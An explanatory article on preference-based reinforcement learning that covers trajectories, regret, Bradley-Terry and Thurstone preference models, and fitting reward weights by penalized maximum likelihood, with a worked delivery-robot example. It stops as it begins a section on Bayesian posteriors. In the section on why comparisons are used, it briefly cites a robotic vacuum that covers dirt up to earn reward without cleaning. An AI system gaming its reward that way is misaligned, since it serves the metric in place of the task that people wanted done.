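# Generalized linear models for preference-based reinforcement learning: fitting reward weights from comparisons, and regret guarantees with and without prior data

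## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and how is a learner judged?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from comparisons between behaviours. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a numerical reward for what the program does, and the program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. In the preference-based version, a person instead picks the better of two recorded attempts at a task. The program has to infer from many such choices what the person wants and which behaviour achieves it. Engineers have used the method to train robots and language models.

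### States, actions and trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process without rewards. At each step the world is in some state, the learner takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Those probabilities are the dynamics, written P. An episode lasts H steps, after which the world resets. For a robot carrying a cup of water across a room, the state might be the robot's position and the tilt of the cup, an action is a command to the motors, and an episode is one crossing.

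A trajectory, written τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Running the same policy twice can produce different trajectories, because the dynamics involve chance and the policy may too.

The theory assumes that the person's choices depend on a hidden score. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2023) describes each trajectory τ by a list of d numbers, its features φ(τ). The trajectory's score s(τ) is the sum of these features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The further one trajectory's score is above the other's, the more likely the person is to prefer it. The score of a policy, s(π), is the average score of the trajectories it produces, and the best policy, π*, is the one with the highest average.

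The score applies to the whole trajectory and need not be a sum of scores for individual steps. For example, someone may dislike seeing a robot pass the same doorway three times, even if they wouldn't mind any single pass. The best policy may therefore need to remember what has already happened in the episode, so Pacchiano and his co-authors compare their learner with every policy that can use the history as well as the current state.

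### Why ask for comparisons

A reward function has to assign a number to everything that can happen. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why this is difficult. First, a program may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, a reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, and designers find it hard to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a model of cancer treatment, seem to call for an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite numbers, so the designer ends up choosing an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when several aims compete, somebody has to decide how much each counts relative to the others, and often nobody knows.

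*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function. A person also cannot easily demonstrate the movement for a robot that has many joints and looks nothing like a human. People can still recognize a good attempt, though. Some things also have no natural scale, such as the taste of food, which *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* mentions as something most people could compare more easily than grade.

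A comparison gives one bit of information, "the first" or "the second". *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as weaker feedback than a numerical reward at the end of the episode, but it can be easier to learn from. Christiano and his co-authors replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to comparisons of clips and another to exact reward totals for the same kind of clip. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that they were hard to fit. Neither kind of feedback was consistently better on Atari video games. They also found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

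The drawback is that one answer covers H steps. If the robot spills water at step 40 of 200, the person's answer does not identify step 40, and the learner has to work out from comparisons of many trajectories which actions were responsible. This is the credit assignment problem. Judging finished trajectories is easiest for the person. She could compare single actions instead, which would make the learner's job simpler, but as Wirth and colleagues point out, she would then have to foresee the long-term consequences of each action.

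### From search engines to language models

The mathematics of preference-based reinforcement learning began with web search. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) studied how to improve a ranking function from users' clicks. Clicks are a poor absolute measure of satisfaction because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. But if a search engine interleaves the results of two rankings in one list, the clicks indicate which ranking is better. The resulting problem, called the dueling bandit, has no states. In each round the learner picks two options and sees which one wins. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) gave an early formal framework for tasks that unfold over many steps. Work on robots followed, including an arm that learned to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting,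 walking or running. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined comparisons with deep neural networks and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. ChatGPT's training also used this sort of human feedback, after a first stage of imitating good answers.

Guarantees came later than applications. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the first solid ones to *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Novoseller and colleagues. They described a trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair, and their guarantee holds in the limit as the number of rounds grows. Pacchiano and colleagues then proved bounds that hold after any finite number of rounds and for more general features.

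The theory of dueling bandits is hard to apply directly, with each policy as one option, because there are too many policies. With only 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to fix one action for every state and step. The features avoid this problem because a comparison between any two trajectories gives information about the same d unknown weights, and therefore about every other policy.

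### One round of learning

In the protocol of Pacchiano and his co-authors, round t has four steps:

1. The learner chooses two policies, πₜ¹ and πₜ².
2. It runs each of them for one episode, which yields two trajectories.
3. The person compares the trajectories, and the learner receives a 1 if she prefers the first and a 0 if she prefers the second.
4. The learner updates its estimate of the weights and, if it does not know the dynamics, its estimate of those as well.

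Practical systems use looser forms of comparison. In experiments by Christiano's team, people compared clips lasting one or two seconds, and could also declare a tie or decline to compare. They typically answered a query in three to five seconds, and they judged less than 1% of the program's behaviour. The rest of the time, the program trained using its current estimate of the reward.

In online learning, the learner's choices determine which comparisons it sees. In offline learning, it receives a fixed set of data and cannot ask for more. The difference matters because a learner that improves will reach situations the old data do not cover. When Christiano and his co-authors collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned in the video game Pong to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early comparisons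 had captured only part of the reward. Yue and Joachims had a similar complaint about learning from search logs, which reflect only the results the old system showed.

Many methods combine prior data with online learning. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stored set of comparisons and adds new ones online. The paper notes that developers of language models usually collect preferences in fixed batches, so little online interaction is possible. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) starts from demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from an expert, and uses them to narrow the set of policies the online learner may try.

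### Cumulative regret

Regret measures what it costs to learn. Suppose the best policy scores 5 on average, and the learner plays two policies that score 4 and 2. Their average is 3, so the round costs 2. The cumulative regret after T rounds is the sum of these shortfalls:

R_T = Σₜ ( s(π*) − ½ s(πₜ¹) − ½ s(πₜ²) ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The learner never observes the regret R_T, since the scores stay hidden. Regret is used to analyze algorithms. A theorem about an algorithm typically bounds R_T by some function of T, with high probability, and the growth rate of that function is what matters. The table compares a regret of 2√T with a regret of 2T.

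| Rounds T | Total, if 2√T | Per round | Total, if 2T | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

In the √T case, total regret keeps rising, but the average loss per round tends to zero, so the learner plays almost as well as the best policy in nearly all rounds. Regret with this property is called sublinear. Halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds at √T, but sixteen times as many at T to the power ¾, the rate that Yue and Joachims proved for their first algorithm.

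In the 2T case, the millionth round adds as much regret as the first. A learner that always picked policies at random would learn nothing and also have linear regret. But a learner that had found the best policy would have linear regret too if it kept pairing that policy with a bad one, so linear regret shows only that a learner fails to act on what it has learned.

Some researchers do not count that last case as a loss. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) distinguishes average regret, as defined above, from weak regret, which counts only the shortfall of the better of the two options. If the best policy scores 5 and the learner plays it against one that scores 1, the average regret of the round is 2 and the weak regret is 0. Weak regret makes sense for a service that suggests two restaurants, because the diner eats at the better one.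 It is also easier to keep low because, as *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) explains, one slot can hold the current favourite while the other tries out challengers. Average regret is the natural measure for a robot that must run both policies. It is never smaller than weak regret, so an upper bound on average regret also bounds weak regret.

Under average regret, the learner has to trade off keeping regret low against gaining information. Playing the best policy against itself adds no regret, but in a dueling bandit each side of that comparison wins with probability one half whatever the scores are, so the result gives no information. With states, two runs of the same policy can differ, so comparing them gives a little information. To learn more, the learner has to play policies that may be worse.

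Regret can also be measured in preferences instead of scores. Yue and Joachims took the probability that the best option beats the chosen ones and subtracted one half. In web search, this corresponds to the share of users who would have preferred the best ranking. The choice of measure makes little difference to the theory. For features and weights of length at most 1, Pacchiano and his co-authors proved that preference regret is between about 0.13 and 0.5 times score regret, so if one is sublinear, the other is too.

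### Judging only the final policy

Simple regret depends only on the policy the learner recommends at the end, not on losses during learning. If that policy is π̂, its simple regret is s(π*) − s(π̂). Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two kinds of trial to show how this differs from cumulative regret. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the wrong treatment suffers, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company testing formulas for a cream cares only about the product it finally sells, so simple regret is the right measure.

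A guarantee on cumulative regret also implies one on simple regret. If the learner recommends a policy drawn at random from the 2T it has played, the expected simple regret equals the average loss per round, R_T/T. In the table's √T case, this average is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

However, the best algorithm for one measure may not be the best for the other. Bubeck and colleagues studied bandits with a finite number of options and direct rewards, where good algorithms for cumulative regret try each inferior option only about log T times in T rounds. With so few trials, an unlucky start can make the best option look bad, so simple regret cannot shrink faster than polynomially in T. Trying all options equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially, but cumulative regret then grows linearly. These rates apply when T is large. For small or moderate T, they found that algorithms designed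 for cumulative regret could still give the better recommendation.

Research on preference-based learning uses both measures. Agnihotri and colleagues choose simple regret because people usually evaluate a language model after training has finished. Macuglia and colleagues choose cumulative regret because they are concerned with robots and health care, where a bad policy can do damage while the learner is still exploring.

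### Symbols

Five quantities recur in the bounds. The "length" of a list of numbers means its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | number of online rounds, each with two episodes and one comparison |
| d | number of features that describe a trajectory |
| H | number of steps in an episode |
| B | upper limit on the length of the feature vector φ(τ) |
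| W | upper limit on the length of the vector of true weights, w* |

The learner knows B and W in advance. B can depend on H, although the notation doesn't show it. If a trajectory's features are the sum of one vector per step, each of length at most B′, then B can be as large as B′H. The limits B and W keep every score between −BW and BW, so the regret in any round is at most 2BW.

A regret bound is informative only when it is below that ceiling. If BW = 1, any learner has regret of at most 2T, so a guarantee of 1,000√T improves on this only after 250,000 rounds. Published bounds often use the notation Õ(√T), which leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so two algorithms with the same Õ(√T) bound can need very different numbers of comparisons in practice.

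## How does a generalized linear model turn trajectory features into a preference probability?

A trajectory's score is hidden, so the learner needs a rule that connects scores to the choices it can observe. The rule of Pacchiano and colleagues has three steps. A known function, the feature map φ, gives the trajectory's features φ(τ). Their sum, weighted by the unknown reward weights w*, is the score, written as an inner product: s(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w*⟩. An increasing curve σ, the link function, then turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory:

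P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( s(τ₁) − s(τ₂) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". Here σ is the logistic function, which increases from 0 to 1 and is ½ when the scores are equal.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a warehouse, and the two entries of φ(τ) are the distance covered, in hundreds of metres, and the number of bumps. Let w* = (2, −1), so every hundred metres adds 2 to the score and every bump subtracts 1.

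A trip of 300 metres with two bumps scores 4, and a trip of 200 metres with two bumps scores 2. The features differ by (1, 0) and the scores by 2, so the person prefers the longer trip with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If the longer trip had four bumps, the features would differ by (1, 2). The extra distance and bumps would cancel out, and she would choose each trip half the time.

| Extra distance | Extra bumps | Score difference | Probability of preferring the first trip |
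|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

Only differences matter. The probability is 0.88 whether the trips are 300 and 200 metres long or 900 and 800.

### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

With the logistic curve, the probability can also take the form

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = e^s(τ₁) / ( e^s(τ₁) + e^s(τ₂) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had proposed it for chess players in the 1920s. Each item has a positive "worth", here e raised to the power of its score, and its probability of winning is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. The robot's trips with scores 4 and 2 have worths of about 54.6 and 7.4, so the odds favor the first by about 7.4 to 1.

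*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) applies the model to a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The fitted worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the model predicts that the third would win 62% of the time. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model for these data.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways to derive the formula. One starts from the idea that odds should multiply, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. The log-odds then add along any chain of comparisons. This is possible only if each item has its own number and the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two numbers. This condition is strong, because any two of the three probabilities determine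 the third.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with the person instead. He noticed that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions, and he concluded that an item's impression on them fluctuates. In the simplest version of his model, each impression is the item's score plus normally distributed noise. The noise has the same spread for every item and is independent between the two items. The person picks whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. If each impression has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, and so

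P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ( (s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)) / √2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The same story with a different noise distribution, the extreme-value distribution, yields the Bradley-Terry model.

Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. Stretching the normal curve to Φ(x/1.7) matches it to the logistic curve near the middle, and both then give a probability of 0.88 at a score difference of 2. They differ more, proportionally, when a choice is nearly certain. At a difference of 6, the worse item wins about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 4,800 under the normal curve.

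Both are generalized linear models, in which the expected value of an outcome is a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of known quantities. The outcome here is 1 if the first trajectory wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected value is the probability of a win. The known quantities are the entries of φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), and the weights are w*. The curve σ must satisfy σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so that swapping the two trajectories swaps their win probabilities. (Statisticians usually reserve the name "link function" for the inverse of σ, which turns a probability back into a score difference.) Standard software for generalized linear models can estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, as *Bradley-Terry Models in R* points out.

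Bradley and Terry gave every item a separate worth, which works for four products but not for millions of trajectories. According to the entry *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, A. Springall later made the logarithm of the worth a weighted sum of known variables. Here, the variables are the features φ and the weights are w*. Two trajectories with the same features must therefore have the same score. A later version of *Bradley-Terry Models in R* relaxes this restriction by adding a random term for each item, but the model of Pacchiano and his co-authors has no such term.

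### Choosing the features

The feature map determines which preferences the model can express. *Dueling Posterior Sampling* uses state-action counts. A designer could also use the final state or the full sequence of actions, two of the examples in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019). At the extreme, every possible trajectory could have its own feature, equal to 1 for that trajectory and 0 for all others. The table compares three maps in an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps.

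| Feature map | Number of features | What the score can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Count of each state-action pair | 40 | How often each pair occurs, but not in what order |
| Final state | 10 | Only where the episode ends |
| One feature per trajectory | 102,400,000 | Anything |

The last map can express any preference, but with it, a comparison between two trajectories gives no information about the others. A short list of features lets the learner generalize from few comparisons, as long as the list includes what the person cares about. If she dislikes bumps and the only feature is the final state, no choice of weights can represent her preferences. In experiments by Macuglia and colleagues, learning went better when the features were closer to the true reward.

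When the features are sums over steps, so is the score, and each step's reward depends on the state and action at that step. There is then an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the step number. If the score is not such a sum, the best action can also depend on earlier states and actions.

For example, suppose the parcel's recipient minds only whether it arrives scratched. We can then replace the bump count with a feature that equals 1 if the robot bumped into anything, and give it a weight of −3. Near the end of the trip, the robot can enter a crowded corridor, where it will cover another hundred metres but is certain to bump into something. If it has had no bumps so far, entering changes the score by 2 − 3 = −1, so it should stay out. If it has already had a bump, the parcel is scratched anyway and entering adds 2, so it should enter. The best action therefore depends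 on whether the robot has already had a bump, as well as on where it is.

A designer could fix this example by adding "has bumped into something" to the state, which would double the number of states. Features that depend on more of the past would require many more states.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the preference probabilities. Comparisons can therefore show that one trajectory is better than another, but not whether either is good. Bradley and Terry fixed the constant by convention, requiring the worths to add up to 1. Comparisons also can't determine the weight of a feature that has the same value in every trajectory, because changing that weight shifts every score equally. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the constant raises or lowers every policy's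 score by the same amount.

A more serious gap appears when the compared trajectories never differ in some direction. Suppose the warehouse floor is so cluttered that every extra hundred metres brings exactly two extra bumps. All feature differences are then multiples of (1, 2), and the person chooses at random every time. The true weights (2, −1) explain her choices, but so do (0, 0), (20, −10) and even (−2, 1), which makes distance bad and bumps good. In general, the learner can add to w* any vector at right angles to all the observed feature differences without changing any of their probabilities.

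More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but one between trips with equal bumps and different distances would begin to separate the candidates. The ambiguity is harmless if the robot can never make such a trip. But if it later finds a clear corridor, the old comparisons can't be used to determine whether the robot should take it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data. They assumed that a trajectory's score is the discounted sum of its step rewards and that a person chooses according to the logistic curve. From comparisons of complete trajectories, we cannot learn the reward for steps that no trajectory can reach, or detect changes in reward that cancel out over each trajectory. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose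 we give the robot 5 points whenever it enters a corridor and take away 5 whenever it leaves. Every trip that starts and ends outside the corridor has the same total as before, so we cannot detect the change by comparing such trips.

Comparing fragments can detect it, because a fragment that ends inside the corridor now scores 5 points more. Skalse et al. proved that comparing fragments of every length, down to single steps, removes this second ambiguity. Neither ambiguity changes which policy is best in the original environment. The rewards for unreachable steps matter if the environment changes, for instance if someone unlocks a door that was always shut during training.

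### The scale of the weights

Multiplying w* by a positive number keeps the ranking of trajectories but changes the probabilities. For a feature difference of (1, 0), the weights (0.2, −0.1) give a preference probability of 0.55, the weights (2, −1) give 0.88, and the weights (20, −10) give almost exactly 1. The scale therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses. Thurstone's model has the same property, since its unit of measurement is the spread of the judge's impressions.

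Skalse and colleagues multiply the scores by a consistency parameter β to separate how much a person cares about a feature from how carefully they judge. But choices depend only on the product of β and the scores, so someone who cares a great deal about bumps and judges carelessly can produce the same data as someone who cares a little and judges carefully.

A perfectly consistent judge reveals less about the scores than one whose choices follow the logistic curve. Suppose three trips score 0, 1 and 4. One policy always produces the middle trip, and another produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The second policy has the higher average score, 2 against 1. If the best trip scored 1.5 instead of 4, the second policy would have the lower average, 0.75 against 1. A perfectly consistent judge ranks the trips in the same order in both cases, so her answers cannot show which policy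 is better. A judge who follows the logistic curve prefers the best trip to the middle one 95% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

The learner infers how strong a preference is from how often the person's answers vary. This works only if the person's errors follow the assumed curve, and Skalse and his co-authors warn that many other kinds of noise do not carry the same information.

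The bounds B on the length of the feature vectors and W on the length of the weight vector also limit how consistent the person can be. The difference between two feature vectors has length at most 2B, so no preference probability can exceed σ(2BW). If B and W are both 1, this maximum is 0.88.

### Mean scores and win rates

The person compares trajectories, but the learner has to choose between policies, whose trajectories vary from run to run. Pacchiano and his co-authors extend the model to policies by applying σ to the difference between the mean scores:

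P(π₁ ≻ π₂) = σ( s(π₁) − s(π₂) ).

This differs from the win rate, which is how often π₁ would win if the person judged many pairs of trajectories from the two policies. The win rate is the average of σ over those pairs, which generally isn't equal to σ of the average because σ is curved.

Suppose the second policy makes the same trip every time. In nine runs out of ten, the first policy goes a hundred metres further with one extra bump, so its score is 1 higher. In the tenth run it covers the same distance with nine extra bumps, and its score is 9 lower. The mean difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the formula gives a probability of 0.50. But the win rate is

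0.9 × σ(1) + 0.1 × σ(−9) ≈ 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.66.

The first policy wins about two duels in three although the mean scores are equal. Its bad run can lose only one duel, and is almost as likely to lose it with five extra bumps as with ninety. The formula for policies only approximates the average preference over trajectories, though Macuglia and his co-authors describe it as that average. The approximation is good when score differences are small, because the logistic curve stays within 0.02 of a straight line between −1 and 1. The two quantities are exactly equal with a linear link function, which *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* attributes to *Dueling Posterior Sampling*.

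Pacchiano and his co-authors define regret using mean scores. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also keeps expected total reward as its objective, even when the data consist of preferences. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, use win rates instead. Their definition needs only a probability for each pair of trajectories, not scores, but they have to assume that some policy wins at least half its duels against every other policy. Mean scores are better suited to a robot that might occasionally do serious damage, because they take the size of the damage into account. They also rely more heavily on the logistic curve, because the learner gets its information about size from that curve.

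### Score regret and preference regret

Preference regret measures each policy's shortfall in preference probability instead of in score. When B and W are at most 1, the exact bounds that Pacchiano and his co-authors proved are

R_score / (2(e + 1)) ≤ R_preference ≤ R_score / 2.

The bounds hold because σ is roughly linear over the allowed range. A policy whose mean score is x below the best adds σ(x) − ½ to the preference total. This amount divided by x is close to 0.25 when x is small and falls only to 0.19 at x = 2, the largest difference possible when B = W = 1.

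The delivery robot does not meet the condition because its weight vector has length √5, or about 2.2. With larger scores, the curve flattens and preference regret grows more slowly than score regret. A policy that scores 20 below the best has twice the score regret of one that scores 10 below, but each adds almost exactly ½ in preference regret. For any fixed B and W, the ratio of preference regret to score regret has a lower bound above zero, so if one regret is sublinear, the other is too. But that bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(BW), and B may grow with episode length.

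This equivalence holds for σ of the mean difference but not for win rates. If the robot's bad run had ten extra bumps instead of nine, the first policy would still win about 66% of its duels, but its mean score would be 0.1 below the second policy's. If these were the only two policies, a learner that always played the first would have no win-rate regret, but its score regret would grow by 0.1 each round.

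## How are the reward weights fitted from comparisons?

In the robot example we knew the true weights, but a real learner has only a list of comparisons and must estimate the weights from them. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

For comparison i, let xᵢ = φ(τᵢ¹) − φ(τᵢ²) be the difference in features, and let oᵢ be 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and 0 if she preferred the second. Under candidate weights w, the first trajectory wins with probability pᵢ(w) = σ(⟨xᵢ, w⟩). If her errors are independent from one comparison to the next, the probability of all her answers is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

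L(w) = Σᵢ [ oᵢ log pᵢ(w) + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ(w)) ].

This is the log-likelihood, L. Each term is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answer under w. An answer with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11 and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6, so confident wrong predictions lower L the most. Machine-learning researchers usually minimize −L, which they call log-loss or cross-entropy. The formula stays the same when the learner chooses each pair based on earlier answers, because each term depends only on the pair shown and its answer.

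### The gradient and the second derivative

The logistic curve has a simple derivative, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). It follows that log σ(z) has slope 1 − σ(z) and log(1 − σ(z)) has slope −σ(z). In both cases the slope is the answer minus the predicted probability, so by the chain rule

∇L(w) = Σᵢ ( oᵢ − pᵢ(w) ) xᵢ.

Each comparison changes the weights along its feature difference, in proportion to its prediction error. If the current weights give the longer of two trips a 0.88 probability of winning and it wins, the error is 0.12 and the weights change slightly. If it loses, the error is −0.88, and the distance weight changes about seven times as much in the opposite direction.

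Differentiating again gives

∇²L(w) = − Σᵢ pᵢ(w)(1 − pᵢ(w)) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xxᵀ is the outer product, a d × d table whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth entries of x. Along any direction v, the second derivative of L is −Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)⟨xᵢ, v⟩². This is never positive, so L is concave. A concave function has no false summits, and any method that keeps climbing until the gradient is zero has found the best fit.

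The sum is zero, and L is flat, only along untested directions, which are at right angles to every observed feature difference. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.02 when one side wins 98% of the time, so an answer that was nearly certain in advance adds little information about the weights.

Setting the gradient to zero rarely gives a formula for w, so the learner climbs in steps. A gradient step moves uphill by a chosen step size η:

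w ← w + η ∇L(w).

A Newton step uses the second derivative as well. It approximates L by a parabola at the current weights and jumps to the top of the parabola:

w ← w − [∇²L(w)]⁻¹ ∇L(w).

Newton's method needs far fewer steps, but each one requires solving d equations in d unknowns, which takes on the order of d³ operations. It can also overshoot when the starting point is poor, so software usually shortens any step that fails to raise L.

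### Twenty comparisons for the delivery robot

Suppose the person judges ten pairs of trips in which the first is a hundred metres longer and has the same number of bumps, so the feature difference is (1, 0). She prefers the longer trip eight times. She then judges ten pairs in which the first trip has one extra bump and the same length, so the difference is (0, 1), and she prefers the bumpier trip three times. Under the true weights (2, −1), she would prefer the longer trip 8.8 times and the bumpier trip 2.7 times on average, so her choices are close to what we would expect.

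The two groups test one weight each, and the gradient splits into two separate equations. For distance it is 8 − 10σ(w₁) = 0, so the fitted model must reproduce the observed win rate of 0.8. This gives w₁ = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 = 1.39. For bumps, w₂ = log(3/7) = −0.85. Newton's method, starting from zero, gets there in three steps:

| | Distance weight | Bump weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
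| After 1 step | 1.200 | −0.800 |
| After 2 steps | 1.377 | −0.847 |
| After 3 steps | 1.386 | −0.847 |

Ten gradient steps of size 0.1 reach only (1.21, −0.78), about as far as a single Newton step.

Both fitted weights have the right sign, but both are too small. For a difference of (1, 2), which she had never judged, the fitted score difference is 1.39 − 2 × 0.85 = −0.31, so the predicted probability is 0.42 instead of the true 0.50. The error comes from the ratio of the weights. The fitted model treats a hundred metres as worth about 1.6 bumps, when the true value is two. This can make the robot choose the wrong trip. A trip with 500 extra metres and nine extra bumps is better by 1, but the fitted model scores it 0.69 lower than the alternative.

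With so little data, one answer can reverse a prediction. If the longer trip had won nine times instead of eight, its weight would have been log 9 = 2.20, and the prediction for (1, 2) would have risen from 0.42 to 0.62. A fit therefore needs error bars, which the next section covers.

### Separation and the penalty

If the longer trip wins all ten comparisons, the log-likelihood of the distance weight w₁ is 10 log σ(w₁). It equals −1.27 at w₁ = 2, −0.07 at 5 and −0.0005 at 10. It keeps rising with w₁ and has no maximum, so the estimate diverges to infinity. A robot with that estimate would go over any number of bumps to travel one more metre.

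Statisticians call this separation. It happens whenever some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, because doubling those weights makes every observed answer more probable. It is common in small samples. The longer trip has a true 88% chance of winning each comparison, so it wins all ten in 28% of such experiments. Separation is more likely with many features, and it is practically certain when there are no more comparisons than features, because d weights can match any d answers if the feature differences are linearly independent.

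The usual cure is to subtract a penalty for long weight vectors and maximize

L(w) − (λ/2)‖w‖²,

with λ > 0. The gradient gains the term −λw, which pulls the weights towards zero, and the second derivative gains −λ in every direction. The objective is then strictly concave and has exactly one maximum, even under separation. For ten wins out of ten and λ = 1, the condition is 10(1 − σ(w₁)) = w₁, and the solution is about 1.63.

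The penalty also sets the fitted weight vector's component to zero in any direction that no comparison has tested, because the data don't constrain it there. In the cluttered warehouse, where every extra hundred metres brought two bumps, the penalized fit would still give definite weights for distance and bumps, but the penalty, rather than the person's preferences, would determine the split between them.

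Under separation, the size of the weights depends heavily on λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the estimate from 1.63 to 3.36. The penalty also shrinks weights that would be finite without it. With λ = 1, the original twenty comparisons give (0.90, −0.58) instead of (1.39, −0.85). This shrinkage fades with more data, because the likelihood grows with the number of comparisons and the penalty does not. With 800 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the penalized distance weight is 1.38.

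### Projection onto the allowed weights

The penalized estimate ŵ may still be longer than W, the known limit on the true weights. Pacchiano and colleagues replace it with an estimate inside the limit, using a method from earlier work on bandits with yes-or-no rewards. They define the map

gₜ(w) = Σᵢ σ(⟨xᵢ, w⟩) xᵢ + λw,

where the sum runs over the comparisons made before round t. Apart from the penalty term, gₜ(w) adds up the feature differences, each multiplied by the probability of a win that w predicts. At the penalized estimate the gradient is zero, and rearranging that condition shows that gₜ(ŵ) = Σᵢ oᵢxᵢ. This is the same total with the actual answers in place of the predictions. The projected estimate is the allowed w whose predicted total comes closest:

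minimize ‖gₜ(w) − gₜ(ŵ)‖ over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ W.

The length of a vector u here is √(uᵀV⁻¹u), where V = κλI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the data matrix, I is the identity matrix, and κ is one over the smallest slope that σ can have within the limits B and W. Dividing by V puts gaps in different directions on a common scale. A total over n noisy answers fluctuates by roughly √n, so the same gap is less significant in a direction with many comparisons than in one with few.

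The delivery robot shows why projecting through gₜ differs from shortening the vector. With ten wins out of ten for distance, three out of ten for bumps, and λ = 0.1, the penalized estimate is (3.36, −0.81), which has length 3.46. If W is the true length, √5 or about 2.24, scaling the estimate down to W gives (2.17, −0.52). This cuts the bump weight by a third, although the data supported it well. Projection through gₜ gives (2.11, −0.74). It mainly reduces the distance weight, because the predicted win rate barely changes between a weight of 3.4 and one of 2.1.

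The map also makes the later proofs simpler. The difference gₜ(ŵ) − gₜ(w*) is the sum of the person's random errors, each multiplied by its feature difference, minus λw*, so a bound on that noise gives a bound on the distance between the estimate and the truth. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Bandits* that this kind of projection is a non-convex problem, which can be slower to solve than the original fit. Maximizing the penalized likelihood directly over the ball ‖w‖ ≤ W avoids this difficulty because that problem is still concave.

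### A distribution over weights

Maximum likelihood returns a single set of weights. The Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over all of them. It starts from a prior p(w) and multiplies it by the probability of each answer:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) · Πᵢ pᵢ(w)^oᵢ (1 − pᵢ(w))^(1−oᵢ).

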